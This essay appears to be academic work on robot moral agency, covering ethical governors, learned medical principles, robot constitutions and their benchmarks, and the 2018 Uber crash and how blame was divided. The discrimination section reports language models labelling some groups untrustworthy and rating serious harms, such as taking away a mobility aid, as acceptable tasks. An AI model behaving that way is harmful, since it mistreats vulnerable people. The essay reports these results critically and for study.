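Asaro's best evidence for an intermediate category is the treatment of children. Most children are on their way to becoming adults, and the adults around them know roughly what the result will be. A parent who makes a six-year-old apologise is partly training the person she will become. Children also tend to develop the relevant abilities together, usually getting better with age at understanding other people, controlling themselves and giving reasons for what they do. The process is not perfectly even, and a clever fourteen-year-old may argue about fairness as well as an adult but be unable to resist a dare. Still, adults can predict a good deal from a child's age.

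There is no comparable way to say how old a robot is. A pharmacy robot might calculate each patient's risk of dying more accurately than any pharmacist, yet be unable to tell that a patient who says "just let me die, then" is joking. Semler does not count toddlers as moral agents because, although they can act, they lack moral concepts. She notes that some existing AI systems can use moral concepts appropriately, at least in a simple sense. A robot controlled by such a system might talk sensibly about fairness without being an agent of the relevant kind. The toddler and the robot would each lack something the other had, so neither would clearly be further along a single scale.

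Behdadi and Munthe think the comparison with children may suit very advanced machines that learn from experience much as children do. They quote Frances Grodzinsky and her co-authors, who suggest that such a machine could move so far from its design that nobody could recognise the designer's intentions in it. But moving away from a design does not necessarily make a machine more fit for responsibility. A robot that learned to hurry past confused patients would also have departed from its designers' intentions, and it would be less fit for responsibility than before.

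Asaro's comparison still has some force despite the differences between robots and children. Some people with severe intellectual disabilities will never develop as most children do, but other people may still hold them responsible for some of their actions. A woman with dementia may be able to decide what to eat and whom to see after she can no longer manage her savings. Her abilities are uneven and she is not developing towards anything, yet it makes sense to treat her as responsible in some parts of her life. She may therefore be a better model for a robot than a child is. But her family trusts her with these decisions because they can see that she still understands and cares about what she is deciding, and critics doubt that robots do.

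### Including machines in moral practices

Behdadi and Munthe think philosophers should ask how, and how far, people should include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency, instead of asking what a moral agent is and whether machines qualify. In their survey of the debate, they find so many meanings of "moral agent" that people who seem to disagree may not be discussing the same thing. How, and how far, to include a machine would depend on the value of its task, the harm it could do, and the wider effects of sharing responsibility with it.

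Under this approach, hospital managers could ask separately whether a robot may refuse an order, whether it must give reasons for its rankings, whether its record can replace a nurse's signature for morphine, and whether anyone should blame it for a mistake. They might require reasons from the robot and still decide that blaming it is pointless. A robot could then take part in more or fewer moral practices without anyone having to measure how much moral agency it had.

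A nurse's signature is valuable partly because she understands what she is signing and can face consequences if it is false. To decide whether a robot's record could replace her signature, the hospital would have to return to some of the old questions about what the robot understands and what consequences it could face. Behdadi and Munthe accept that the old arguments can still be useful as reasons for or against including a machine in a particular practice.

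They also suggest that, when in doubt, people should err on the side of treating too many things as moral agents. This caution makes more sense for moral patients, because ignoring something that can suffer may wrong it badly. Mistakenly treating a robot as a moral agent carries a different risk. As Asaro warned, people could use the robot to escape blame.

Behdadi and Munthe acknowledge a "demarcation problem", like the one in debates about the moral status of animals. A criterion that keeps robots out of a moral practice may also exclude some people who belong in it, and one that includes all those people may let in some robots. For example, requiring participants to feel guilt would exclude people who feel none, while requiring them only to follow rules reliably might admit a well-made delivery robot. Behdadi and Munthe are unsure how serious the problem is. It would be less serious if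 each practice had its own criterion. For instance, a man who never feels guilty can still owe his neighbour for a broken window, and a robot can explain how it ranked patients without having to apologise to them.

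## How ethical reasoning is built into robots, and how well it works

For about twenty years, engineers have been giving robots ethical rules to follow. The early systems each handled one narrow task, as Asaro recommended. In many newer robots, large models trained on text and images plan the robot's actions, and these models can generate text about almost any moral question. Both kinds of system fail in ways that help show how far up Asaro's scale a robot has moved, if at all.

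### A governor for armed robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed his "ethical governor" for armed military robots in the late 2000s. He named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. When the robot's other software generates a command to fire, the governor checks it against two kinds of coded constraint. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and forbid actions such as attacking a protected site. Obligations come from the mission's orders and specify what the robot should attack. The governor allows the shot only if it breaks no prohibition and fulfils at least one obligation. It also estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a weapon and a firing position that would reduce it.

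Arkin and his colleagues tested a prototype governor in simulation. One scenario came from a 2006 incident in which American forces photographed a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral in Afghanistan but did not attack because the fighters were in a cemetery. The governor blocked the simulated attack too.

That result depended on the simulation supplying the facts that the people below were fighters and the ground was a cemetery. The software did not have to work this out from a blurred image. If a real drone mistook a wedding party for fighters in open country, the governor would find no prohibition against firing.

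Arkin also designed an "ethical adaptor", which adjusts the constraints based on the results of the robot's actions. Formosa and Ryan explain in *Making Moral Machines* that it can only make them stricter. The adaptor keeps a score that Arkin calls guilt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot predicts a strike will harm no civilians, but the strike injures two and the score rises from 0 to 4. If the limit for heavy missiles is 3, the robot cannot use them again on that mission. The adaptor cannot question the orders that led to the strike, as a soldier who felt guilty might.

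Arkin does not claim that any of this makes the robot a moral agent. *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior* (St Amant, Brewer and Fields, 2018) quotes his summary: "The robot is off the hook regarding responsibility."

### Learning a principle from cases

Arkin's rules came from existing law. The philosopher Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson wanted a program to find its own rule for balancing duties, using cases on which ethicists agree. They score each possible action on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. A learning program then compares the actions in pairs and searches for a rule that selects the ethicists' choice in every case.

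The medical program MedEthEx used three duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. It derived a principle for handling treatment refusals from four training cases. The principle is that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and if accepting it would either do some harm or seriously fail to do good.

In 2010 the Andersons described a small humanoid robot, a Nao, that used a similar principle when reminding patients to take their medicine. A doctor enters the time of each dose, how much harm a missed dose could do, and how long the harm would take to develop. If the patient refuses, the values change as the hours pass, and the robot may eventually notify the doctor.

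Suppose a patient who has slept badly and is slightly confused refuses her heart medicine. The values below are invented but follow the Andersons' scheme.

| Duty | Accept the refusal | Notify the doctor | Difference in favour of notifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect autonomy | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Avoid harm | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| Do good | −1 | +1 | +2 |

Accepting the patient's refusal of her heart medicine scores only +1 on autonomy because she is confused, and it would do some harm. Under the MedEthEx principle, the robot therefore notifies the doctor. If she had refused a vitamin pill, accepting would score 0 on harm and −1 on doing good, which is not serious enough to notify the doctor, so the robot would accept her refusal. It would also accept her refusal if she were clear-headed, even for the heart medicine. With a care robot that gives her refusal a fixed weight, by contrast, a large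 enough harm would always outweigh it.

The Andersons later tested a more general version of the system, called GenEth. They put 28 questions to five ethicists, who agreed with the system in 123 of their 140 answers, or about 88 per cent. This is good evidence that the method can reproduce a consensus among ethicists. The method doesn't help where ethicists disagree, because the program then has no agreed cases to learn from. In the example above, somebody also has to decide that the patient is confused before the principle can apply, and that decision requires much of the moral judgement.

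### Robots that simulate outcomes

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, built a robot that compares outcomes instead of duties. In experiments he and his colleagues published in 2014, one small wheeled robot had to cross an arena containing a "hole". Other robots stood in for people and would roll into the hole unless stopped. Before each move, the first robot simulated its possible next actions and predicted what would happen to itself and to the others. It carried on towards its goal unless somebody was in danger, in which case it chose the action it predicted would cause the least harm. This usually meant driving into the other robot's path to make it turn away.

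With one robot to save, the rescuing robot succeeded in every trial. With two, it saved neither in 14 of 33 trials, because it would start towards one, recalculate, and turn towards the other until it was too late for both. Bryson (2016), in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, calls this dithering and notes that anything with several conflicting goals can do it. An engineer could probably reduce the dithering by making the robot stick with whichever rescue it had started. The robot would then succeed more often, although the outcomes it was programmed to value would be the same.

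Winfield writes in Robohub that he asked the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper whether the robot counts as ethical. She thought it did in a limited sense, because any plausible moral theory has to give some weight to consequences. Winfield classes it as an explicit ethical agent on Moor's scale, since it predicts consequences and selects among them by rule. He also calls it an "ethical zombie", because its rules compel it to minimise harm and it cannot justify its choices afterwards. He thinks the step from explicit to full ethical agency is far larger than the earlier steps.

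In 2018 Winfield and Dieter Vanderelst showed that a small change to the code could turn a helpful robot of this kind into a competitive or aggressive one. The robot still simulated consequences just as well, but used the simulation to pick different outcomes. So the ability to predict what will happen to people does not by itself make a robot behave better, and anyone who can edit the code can change the robot's ethics.

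### Robots with written constitutions

In 2009 some roboticists dismissed the idea of building in Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because the laws "are in English". Language models have removed that obstacle. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot constitution as a list of rules in ordinary language that engineers place at the start of a model's instructions. The model also receives a camera image, a description of the situation and a proposed action, and must determine whether the action violates the constitution. In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, identifies a violation, cites the rule about fire hazards and recommends turning off the stove first.

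Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind had models write most of the rules. They began with ordinary photographs of homes and offices. One model suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and another edited the picture. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules against the bad ones. One rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

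In a further process, auto-amending, a model generates a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, amends the rule to deal with it, and repeats this until it finds no more problems. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which could stop a surgical robot from making a life-saving cut. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

To test the constitutions, the researchers built a set of questions called the ASIMOV benchmark. Some questions use the edited photographs, and others come from American hospitals' injury reports or from dilemmas in science fiction. The benchmark has almost three million instructions, but people labelled only 1,140 of them as desirable or undesirable. The score is the percentage of a model's judgements that match these labels. The best generated constitution scored 84.3 per cent, which was higher than the score with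 any human-written constitution in the comparison or with no constitution. Auto-amending raised one generated constitution's score from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent.

Even the best score means disagreement on about one question in six. The score also counts all disagreements equally, so a robot that refuses to fetch a clean towel is marked down as much as one that agrees to crush rubbish next to a curious child. The questions test judgements about proposed instructions, but to act on those judgements, a robot also has to notice the child while its arm is already moving. Sermanet and colleagues suggest a separate, protected "safety brain" that would check every instruction before the body carried it out, but they had not built one.

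### Newer tests and newer robots

The benchmark's successor, ASIMOV-2.0, appeared in 2025. It added videos and questions about physical constraints, according to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), which describes the Google models of that time. For example, a model might have to plan a task around a limit on how much force the robot can use. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, reports that all the leading models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, broke such constraints at least 30 per cent of the time. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which introduced ASIMOV-2.0, found that further training in reasoning about safety improved the results.

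Google released a much stronger model for planning robots' actions, Gemini Robotics ER 2, in July 2026. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, say that it stops a humanoid robot when a person comes near and restarts it only when the area is clear. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a software company's blog post, reproduces the scores from Google's chart:

| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting people within a metre |
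|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

Google ran these tests on its own product, but an improvement this large in a few months would be hard to dismiss. The product is still some way from being accurate enough for a busy ward. At the test's error rate, a robot that checked for people 1,000 times a day would get about 70 checks wrong.

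Google seems to agree. In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, Google DeepMind warns that the ability to detect people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), it tells customers not to use the model for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare and transport. A hospital that put this model in charge of its pharmacy robot would break those terms.

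Another new Google benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures a planning model's ability to refuse unsafe actions, predict whether a task is possible, and ask a person for help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Asking for help is useful only if someone is available to answer.

Physical tests remain scarce, partly because they are dangerous. *LEASH* (2026), which tests a method for keeping model-controlled robot arms safe, reports 3,312 runs in simulation but only 143 on a real arm. The researchers left one model, GPT-6 Luna, out of the physical tests because it had moved the arm unpredictably in earlier trials. That was sensible, but the physical results therefore cover only the models that seemed safe enough to test.

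### Discrimination and dangerous requests

A robot can do well on questions about stoves and chainsaws and still treat some people worse than others. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Hundt and colleagues tested several language models on the kinds of questions a robot's software might send them. When asked whom a robot should trust, models labelled "gypsy" and "mute" people untrustworthy, but not "European" or "able-bodied" people.

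Hundt and colleagues also asked the models which tasks would be acceptable for a robot. Every model rated as acceptable at least one task that could cause serious harm. For some models, these tasks included taking away a person's mobility aid, which could prevent a wheelchair user from leaving the room.

The models were older than those in Google's 2026 comparison and answered in text without controlling a robot, so the results do not show how often a current robot would do such things. Still, they show that tests that score one instruction at a time can miss discrimination. Suppose a hospital robot refuses 5% of requests from most patients but 20% from Roma patients. Each refusal might look reasonable, since the robot can say it was busy or the request was unclear. The discrimination becomes visible only when someone compares the two groups, and the hospital is as responsible for doing that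 as the robot's designers are.

### Ranked norms in MoralityGym

Robots can also learn by trial and error, receiving rewards for good results and penalties for bad ones. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works when moral norms conflict. Its benchmark has 98 scenarios based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless somebody diverts or stops it, killing fewer people. A simulated robot moves around a grid and can pull levers and push people.

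The designers of a test rank the norms, and the robot gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well it complied with each one. The overall score is a weighted average of these scores. With two norms, the lower-ranked one has a weight of 1 and the higher-ranked one has a weight of 2/β, where β is the smallest difference in compliance that the designers care about. If β is 0.01, the higher-ranked norm has a weight of 200.

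In one scenario, five people die if the robot does nothing. If it flips a switch, three die instead, and if it pushes a bystander onto the track, only the bystander dies. The first norm is to avoid causing harm by pushing someone. The second is to minimise deaths, and its score is 1 minus the number of deaths divided by five. Flipping the switch therefore scores 1 on the first norm and 0.4 on the second. If the norm against pushing ranks higher, the overall score is (200 × 1 + 1 × 0.4) / 201, or 0.997. The same calculation gives the other scores:

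| Action | Deaths | Score if not pushing ranks higher | Score if minimising deaths ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The designers choose the ranking that determines which action is best. In the first column of scores, saving two lives is worth only 0.002, so a robot could score almost perfectly while letting two people die for no reason. Rosen and colleagues mention a different limitation, that a strict ranking cannot represent a tragic dilemma between norms of equal force.

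In a comparison of several learning methods, a robot that acted at random scored 0.297 on the standard version of the trolley problem. A robot rewarded only for reaching its goal learned its task well but behaved worse than chance, scoring 0.037. Adding a penalty for breaking the norms raised the score to 0.935.

The random robot did much better in a scenario that added the option of self-sacrifice, scoring 0.955 against 0.849 for a method designed to keep learning robots within limits. This is probably because a robot moving at random seldom pushes anybody, and the scenario's ranking gives great weight to not pushing. A robot may therefore score high for moral behaviour without any moral reasoning. Asaro's warning about "moral micro-worlds" also applies, since learning to use levers on a grid teaches a robot little about how to act in a hospital corridor.

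### What would count as moving up the scale

One could place a robot on Asaro's scale by how well it behaves, whether it can explain its behaviour, or whether it can revise the standard it follows. Good behaviour is the easiest of these to measure but the weakest evidence of moral intelligence, because a device can behave well without having any. A locked medicine cabinet, for example, never gives a drug to the wrong patient.

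Explanations are better evidence, and language models have made them easy to get. Gemini 1.5 Pro could identify which rule the robot chef would break and explain why. But a model can produce a plausible reason that had little to do with its answer. A tester could check for this by giving the model an image of the same kitchen with the stove off. If the output still cited the danger of leaving a lit stove, that reason could not be based on the image. Part of the ASIMOV benchmark uses questions that nobody can answer without seeing the image, such as whether to put a finger under a particular object, but these test the model's judgement, not its explanation.

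Even a true explanation may not be enough. St Amant and colleagues imagine a man who knows right from wrong and can act on that knowledge but does not care about anything. They think people would worry about having him around even if he had always behaved well. A robot that could choose well and explain its choices might likewise not care about anything. This lack of care matters most when a robot faces situations it wasn't tested in, because a person who cares about a patient has a reason to notice that something has gone wrong even when no rule mentions it.

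The ability to revise a standard comes closest to what Asaro seems to mean by the upper part of his scale, but it is easy to confuse with learning how to meet one. The pharmacy robot that learned from past cases, for instance, never asked whether preventing deaths was the right aim. The systems in this section all learn or calculate within a standard that people control:

| System | What it can work out or change | What people decide |
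|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor and adaptor | Which weapons it may still use | The laws and orders, and how guilt affects weapons |
| The Andersons' system | How to balance duties, from agreed cases | The duties, and which answers are correct |
| Winfield's robot | Which action leads to the least harm | That harm is what matters, and what counts as harm |
| Robots with constitutions | How to apply a rule to a new scene; models can draft amendments | Which rules the robot uses |
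| Robots in MoralityGym | How to act so as to score well | The norms and their ranking |

Auto-amending is the hardest to classify because a model proposed changing "do not injure" to "minimise harm", which looks like a real change of moral standard. But the researchers judge an amendment by whether it brings the model's answers closer to people's, and they want people to review every constitution before a robot uses it. The actual standard is therefore people's preferences, which the rules are meant to record. An amendment that most people disliked would score lower on the benchmark, even if the model argued that those people were mistaken.

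Formosa and Ryan match Asaro's five positions to Moor's four by splitting Moor's explicit ethical agents in two. They equate moral intelligence with competence in one area, such as war or medicine, and dynamic moral intelligence with competence in almost any area. This seems to me to mix two things that Asaro keeps apart.

Language models have made robots' moral competence much broader, but they haven't necessarily enabled robots to change their standards. A robot running on a large language model can talk about war, medicine and housework, yet it may follow the same constitution for years. By contrast, a robot that keeps learning about rationing a single drug would be dynamic but narrow.

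Engineers also have good reasons not to want that ability. A new standard can be worse than the old one, as it was in Vanderelst and Winfield's aggressive robot.

### Extending autonomy in steps

If nobody can tell in advance how far to trust a robot, one option is to start with tight limits and relax them as it proves reliable. California does this with driverless cars. A company needs one permit to test them with a safety driver, another to test them without one, and a third to offer them to the public. Similarly, a hospital with a pharmacy robot could have a pharmacist approve every selection for the first few months, then only those that involve a shortage, and later a random sample.

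This requires a lot of evidence. If a robot makes 3,000 independent decisions without a serious error, a statistician can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000. For the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the hospital would need 300,000 such decisions. It might also have to start again after an update. St Amant and colleagues imagine questioning a robot about something bad it did and being told that it now runs a newer version of its software. A good record is open to the same doubt, because the older version made those decisions.

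Outside robotics, the AI company Anthropic has made a similar proposal for Claude, its family of language models. In January 2026 it published a constitution setting out the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. For now, Claude is to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight of AI, although it may disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong. Anthropic says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases, but the company decides when there is enough trust and has a commercial interest in that decision. It also asks Claude models for comments on the constitution, so they can suggest changes to their own standard, and then decides which changes to adopt.

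Even a good record is weak evidence of moral autonomy. Thousands of routine selections show that a robot can follow the hospital's rule, but they are little evidence that it would recognise a night when the rule is wrong, because such nights are rare and the staff may disagree about what the robot should have done.

### Whether to build such machines at all

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that researchers had not given good enough reasons for building artificial moral agents, and that commercial development should stop until they did. By an artificial moral agent they mean a robot that reasons about moral questions without human input at the time, and whose reasoning goes beyond safety and security. They don't object to safe robots, but they deny that a robot needs to reason about ethics just because it works somewhere ethically sensitive. A hospital lift, for example,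 carries dying patients but doesn't need to judge whether their claims outweigh those of visitors.

Formosa and Ryan reply to several objections, including some from van Wynsberghe and Robbins. One objection is that nobody can build a machine that is a moral agent. Formosa and Ryan think a very simple one is already possible, though they do not say that anyone should build it. Their example is a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash, so it counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group because that will maximise happiness. But a manufacturer could install identical software to reduce its insurance claims, and the car would do the same thing. It would be odd if only the first car were a moral agent, because the two differ only in their designers' reasons.

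Another objection is that people disagree about ethics, so there is no agreed theory to program. Formosa and Ryan answer that people agree about a good deal, and that war and medicine already have widely accepted principles. Their answer works better for Arkin's cemetery than for a drug shortage. Most doctors accept that they should treat patients fairly and prevent deaths, but when following these principles would mean treating different patients, the robot still needs a way to choose between them.

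A third objection is that people want robots to serve them, and it would be wrong to keep moral agents as slaves. Formosa and Ryan point out that a robot vacuum does not need to be a moral agent, and that a simple agent such as the car in their example would have no important moral status. The objection becomes serious only for much more advanced robots, especially conscious ones. Formosa and Ryan say it would be wrong to mistreat such robots, but that this alone is not a reason against creating them, just as it is not a reason against having children. The comparison with having children is less reassuring if the robots' makers plan to sell them.

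Bryson notes that people design robots and so can choose what robots are like. She thinks people should not build machines that would compete with them for resources, or fear injury and humiliation, because machines can be useful without these traits. She also thinks designers are responsible for what they design a robot to do, and for its unexpected behaviour, which they have a duty to watch for.

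Bryson still accepts that engineers can program machines to recognise and choose socially acceptable actions. She opposes building a machine whose workings are so obscure that people can influence it only by punishing it, and then treating its bad choices as its own. Arkin's governor and the Andersons' robot are nothing like that, but a large language model comes closer. Bryson argued in 2016 that a trained network is not obscure in this sense, because people understand the general principles of how it learns. A hospital cannot use those principles to predict what a model will do with a particular patient, but that is arguably a reason for the model's makers to test it more thoroughly rather than a reason to excuse them.

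The dispute therefore depends partly on whether a robot with explicit ethical rules does less harm than the same robot without them. The ASIMOV results give the rules some support, since models judged instructions better with the best constitution than with none. But van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reasonably argue that most of those rules concern safety rather than ethics. And nobody has measured whether staff check a robot's decisions less carefully once they hear that it has a constitution.

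## How responsibility is divided when a robot does harm

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat so that she could take over in an emergency.

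The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators had second-by-second data from the car and video of Vasquez, so they could describe what each part of the system did.

### The crash in Tempe

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away and the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software never classified her as a pedestrian.

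| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Predicted path, or what the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still and moving along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
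| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; a one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounded and the car planned to slow down gradually |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions each time it changed the object's classification. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, yet after each change the software treated her as a new object that had not moved. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian.

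Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After detecting an emergency, the software held off braking so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but it didn't warn the operator when the delay began. Once the delay ended, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. By then hard braking could not, so the software sounded an alarm and began to plan a gentle slowdown. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

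Volvo had built emergency braking into the car, but Uber's system switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre got broadly similar results on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on the conflicting commands so that both systems could run at the same time.

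Vasquez looked down towards the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Phone records show that Vasquez's account was streaming a television programme throughout the drive. According to WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said that the programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone.

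Uber had made it more likely that an operator would stop paying attention. People are poor at watching for rare failures, and they get worse as the machine gets more reliable, a problem known as automation complacency. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. In the autumn of 2017 Uber cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber therefore knew that its operators, the only remaining safeguard, sometimes failed. It had no safety department and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing.

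Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test self-driving cars, or to explain how they would keep operators attentive. Shortly before the crash, the governor began requiring a written safety statement, but only for cars with nobody inside. Federal regulators invited companies to assess their own safety and did not evaluate the results.

Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk, and tests found enough methamphetamine in her blood to impair her judgement. The strip between the carriageways had brick paths that looked meant for walking, and signs telling people not to cross there. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

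### Who had to answer for it

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing as contributing factors. The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent more of them and does not assign fault, so these findings do not rank the parties by blame. Federal law bars using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

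Prosecutors did have to decide whom to blame. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the decision on charges to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another county. In a short letter, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons and returned the case to the local office to consider other charges. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona.

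In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road.

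On its face, this outcome contradicts Asaro, who wrote in 2006 that drivers are largely responsible for the safe use of ordinary cars, but that with an automated driver "the designers take over that responsibility". The person in the driver's seat in Tempe got a criminal record even though the designers' system was driving the car.

Asaro could reply that he was describing who ought to be responsible, and that Uber did at least settle with the family. He could also point out that he meant a car that drives itself, whereas the one Uber was testing still depended on a human. But the words "take over" suggest that if the designers are responsible, the driver is not. The Tempe crash suggests that designers can become responsible without reducing the driver's responsibility. Uber's engineers became responsible for how the car treated people crossing the road, and Vasquez was still responsible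 for watching it.

People had chosen the delay, the single operator and the disabled brakes. The failures did not come from something the car had learned after leaving the factory, so this was not a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes. The difficulty was deciding how much responsibility to assign to each of the many people involved.

### Moral crumple zones

Vasquez may have been what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though she had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the blamed operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it.

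One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night and with unreliable readings, and they stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but years of flying with automation had given them little practice at this kind of flying. Attributing the crash only to "pilot error" leaves out the people who designed the cockpit and the training.

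The idea fits Tempe well in some respects. Vasquez was the nearest human and the only person convicted, and Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly. The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in her position to respond instantly.

However, the idea of a moral crumple zone fits less well with the operator's control over the car. An attentive driver would have had several seconds to respond. The brake pedal worked, and Uber had trained her to use it. If she was watching television, she knew it was dangerous. A better example would be an operator who was watching the road, received an alarm 0.2 seconds before the impact, and then faced prosecution for failing to stop.

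An operator can be at fault and still receive more of the blame than she deserves. Elish's idea is most useful as a reason to keep investigating after finding the operator's mistake. In Tempe, that would mean asking who decided to remove the second employee and whether anyone at Uber considered what would happen if the remaining one looked away. The idea does not settle those questions or how much blame an operator deserves.

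### Two ways of measuring a contribution

Some computer scientists and engineers have tried to quantify responsibility. In 2004, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed that a factor's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor alone.

They illustrate this with voting. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, any one of her supporters could have changed the result by switching sides, so k is 0 and each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1. If she wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote could change the result, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

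The following toy model applies the measure to a car crash in which all three safeguards fail: the factory brakes, the driving software and the human operator. In one version, any one working safeguard would have prevented the crash, while in the other, at least two would have had to work.

| Version of the toy model | Other changes needed (k) | Degree of responsibility of each failure |
|---|---|---|
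| Any one safeguard would have been enough | 0 | 1 |
| Two safeguards were needed | 1 | 1/2 |

The operator's responsibility is 1/2 because only one other change is needed to make the crash depend on whether she was watching. If she had been watching but both other safeguards had still failed, the car would have crashed anyway. The crash would have depended on her watching if the factory brakes had worked.

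The NTSB's evidence suggests that the real crash was closer to the version in which one safeguard was enough. An attentive driver would probably have stopped in time, and Volvo's brakes did so in most of the simulations. Uber also simulated the crash with a later version of its software, which began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact. On this reading, each of the three failures gets a score of 1.

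Those scores add up to 3, so they are not shares. They also do not measure moral fault. Herzberg would not have died if she had waited for the car to pass, so her decision to cross gets a score of 1 as well. So does the decision to send the car out that night, which was an ordinary part of Uber's business. The measure scores events rather than the people behind them. Uber disabled the factory brakes, wrote the software and left Vasquez without a colleague, but the formula does not combine these into a score for Uber.

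To account for knowledge, Chockler and Halpern define a separate "degree of blame", which averages a person's degree of responsibility over the situations she thought possible when she acted. Suppose an engineer disables the factory brakes, believing that another safeguard will work in 95 per cent of emergencies. She expects her decision to cause a crash in the other 5 per cent, so her degree of blame is 0.05. This is closer to ordinary blame, but it gives a lower score to an engineer who is foolishly optimistic. Fixing that would require using the probabilities she ought to have believed, and courts spend much of a negligence case deciding what those are.

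Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, who study how people work with automation, ask how much a person adds to what the machine already determines. They start with the uncertainty about the outcome, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. They then work out how much uncertainty would remain for somebody who knew all the automation's variables, such as what it detected and what it recommended. The human share is the second quantity divided by the first:

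human share = uncertainty remaining once the automation's variables are known / total uncertainty

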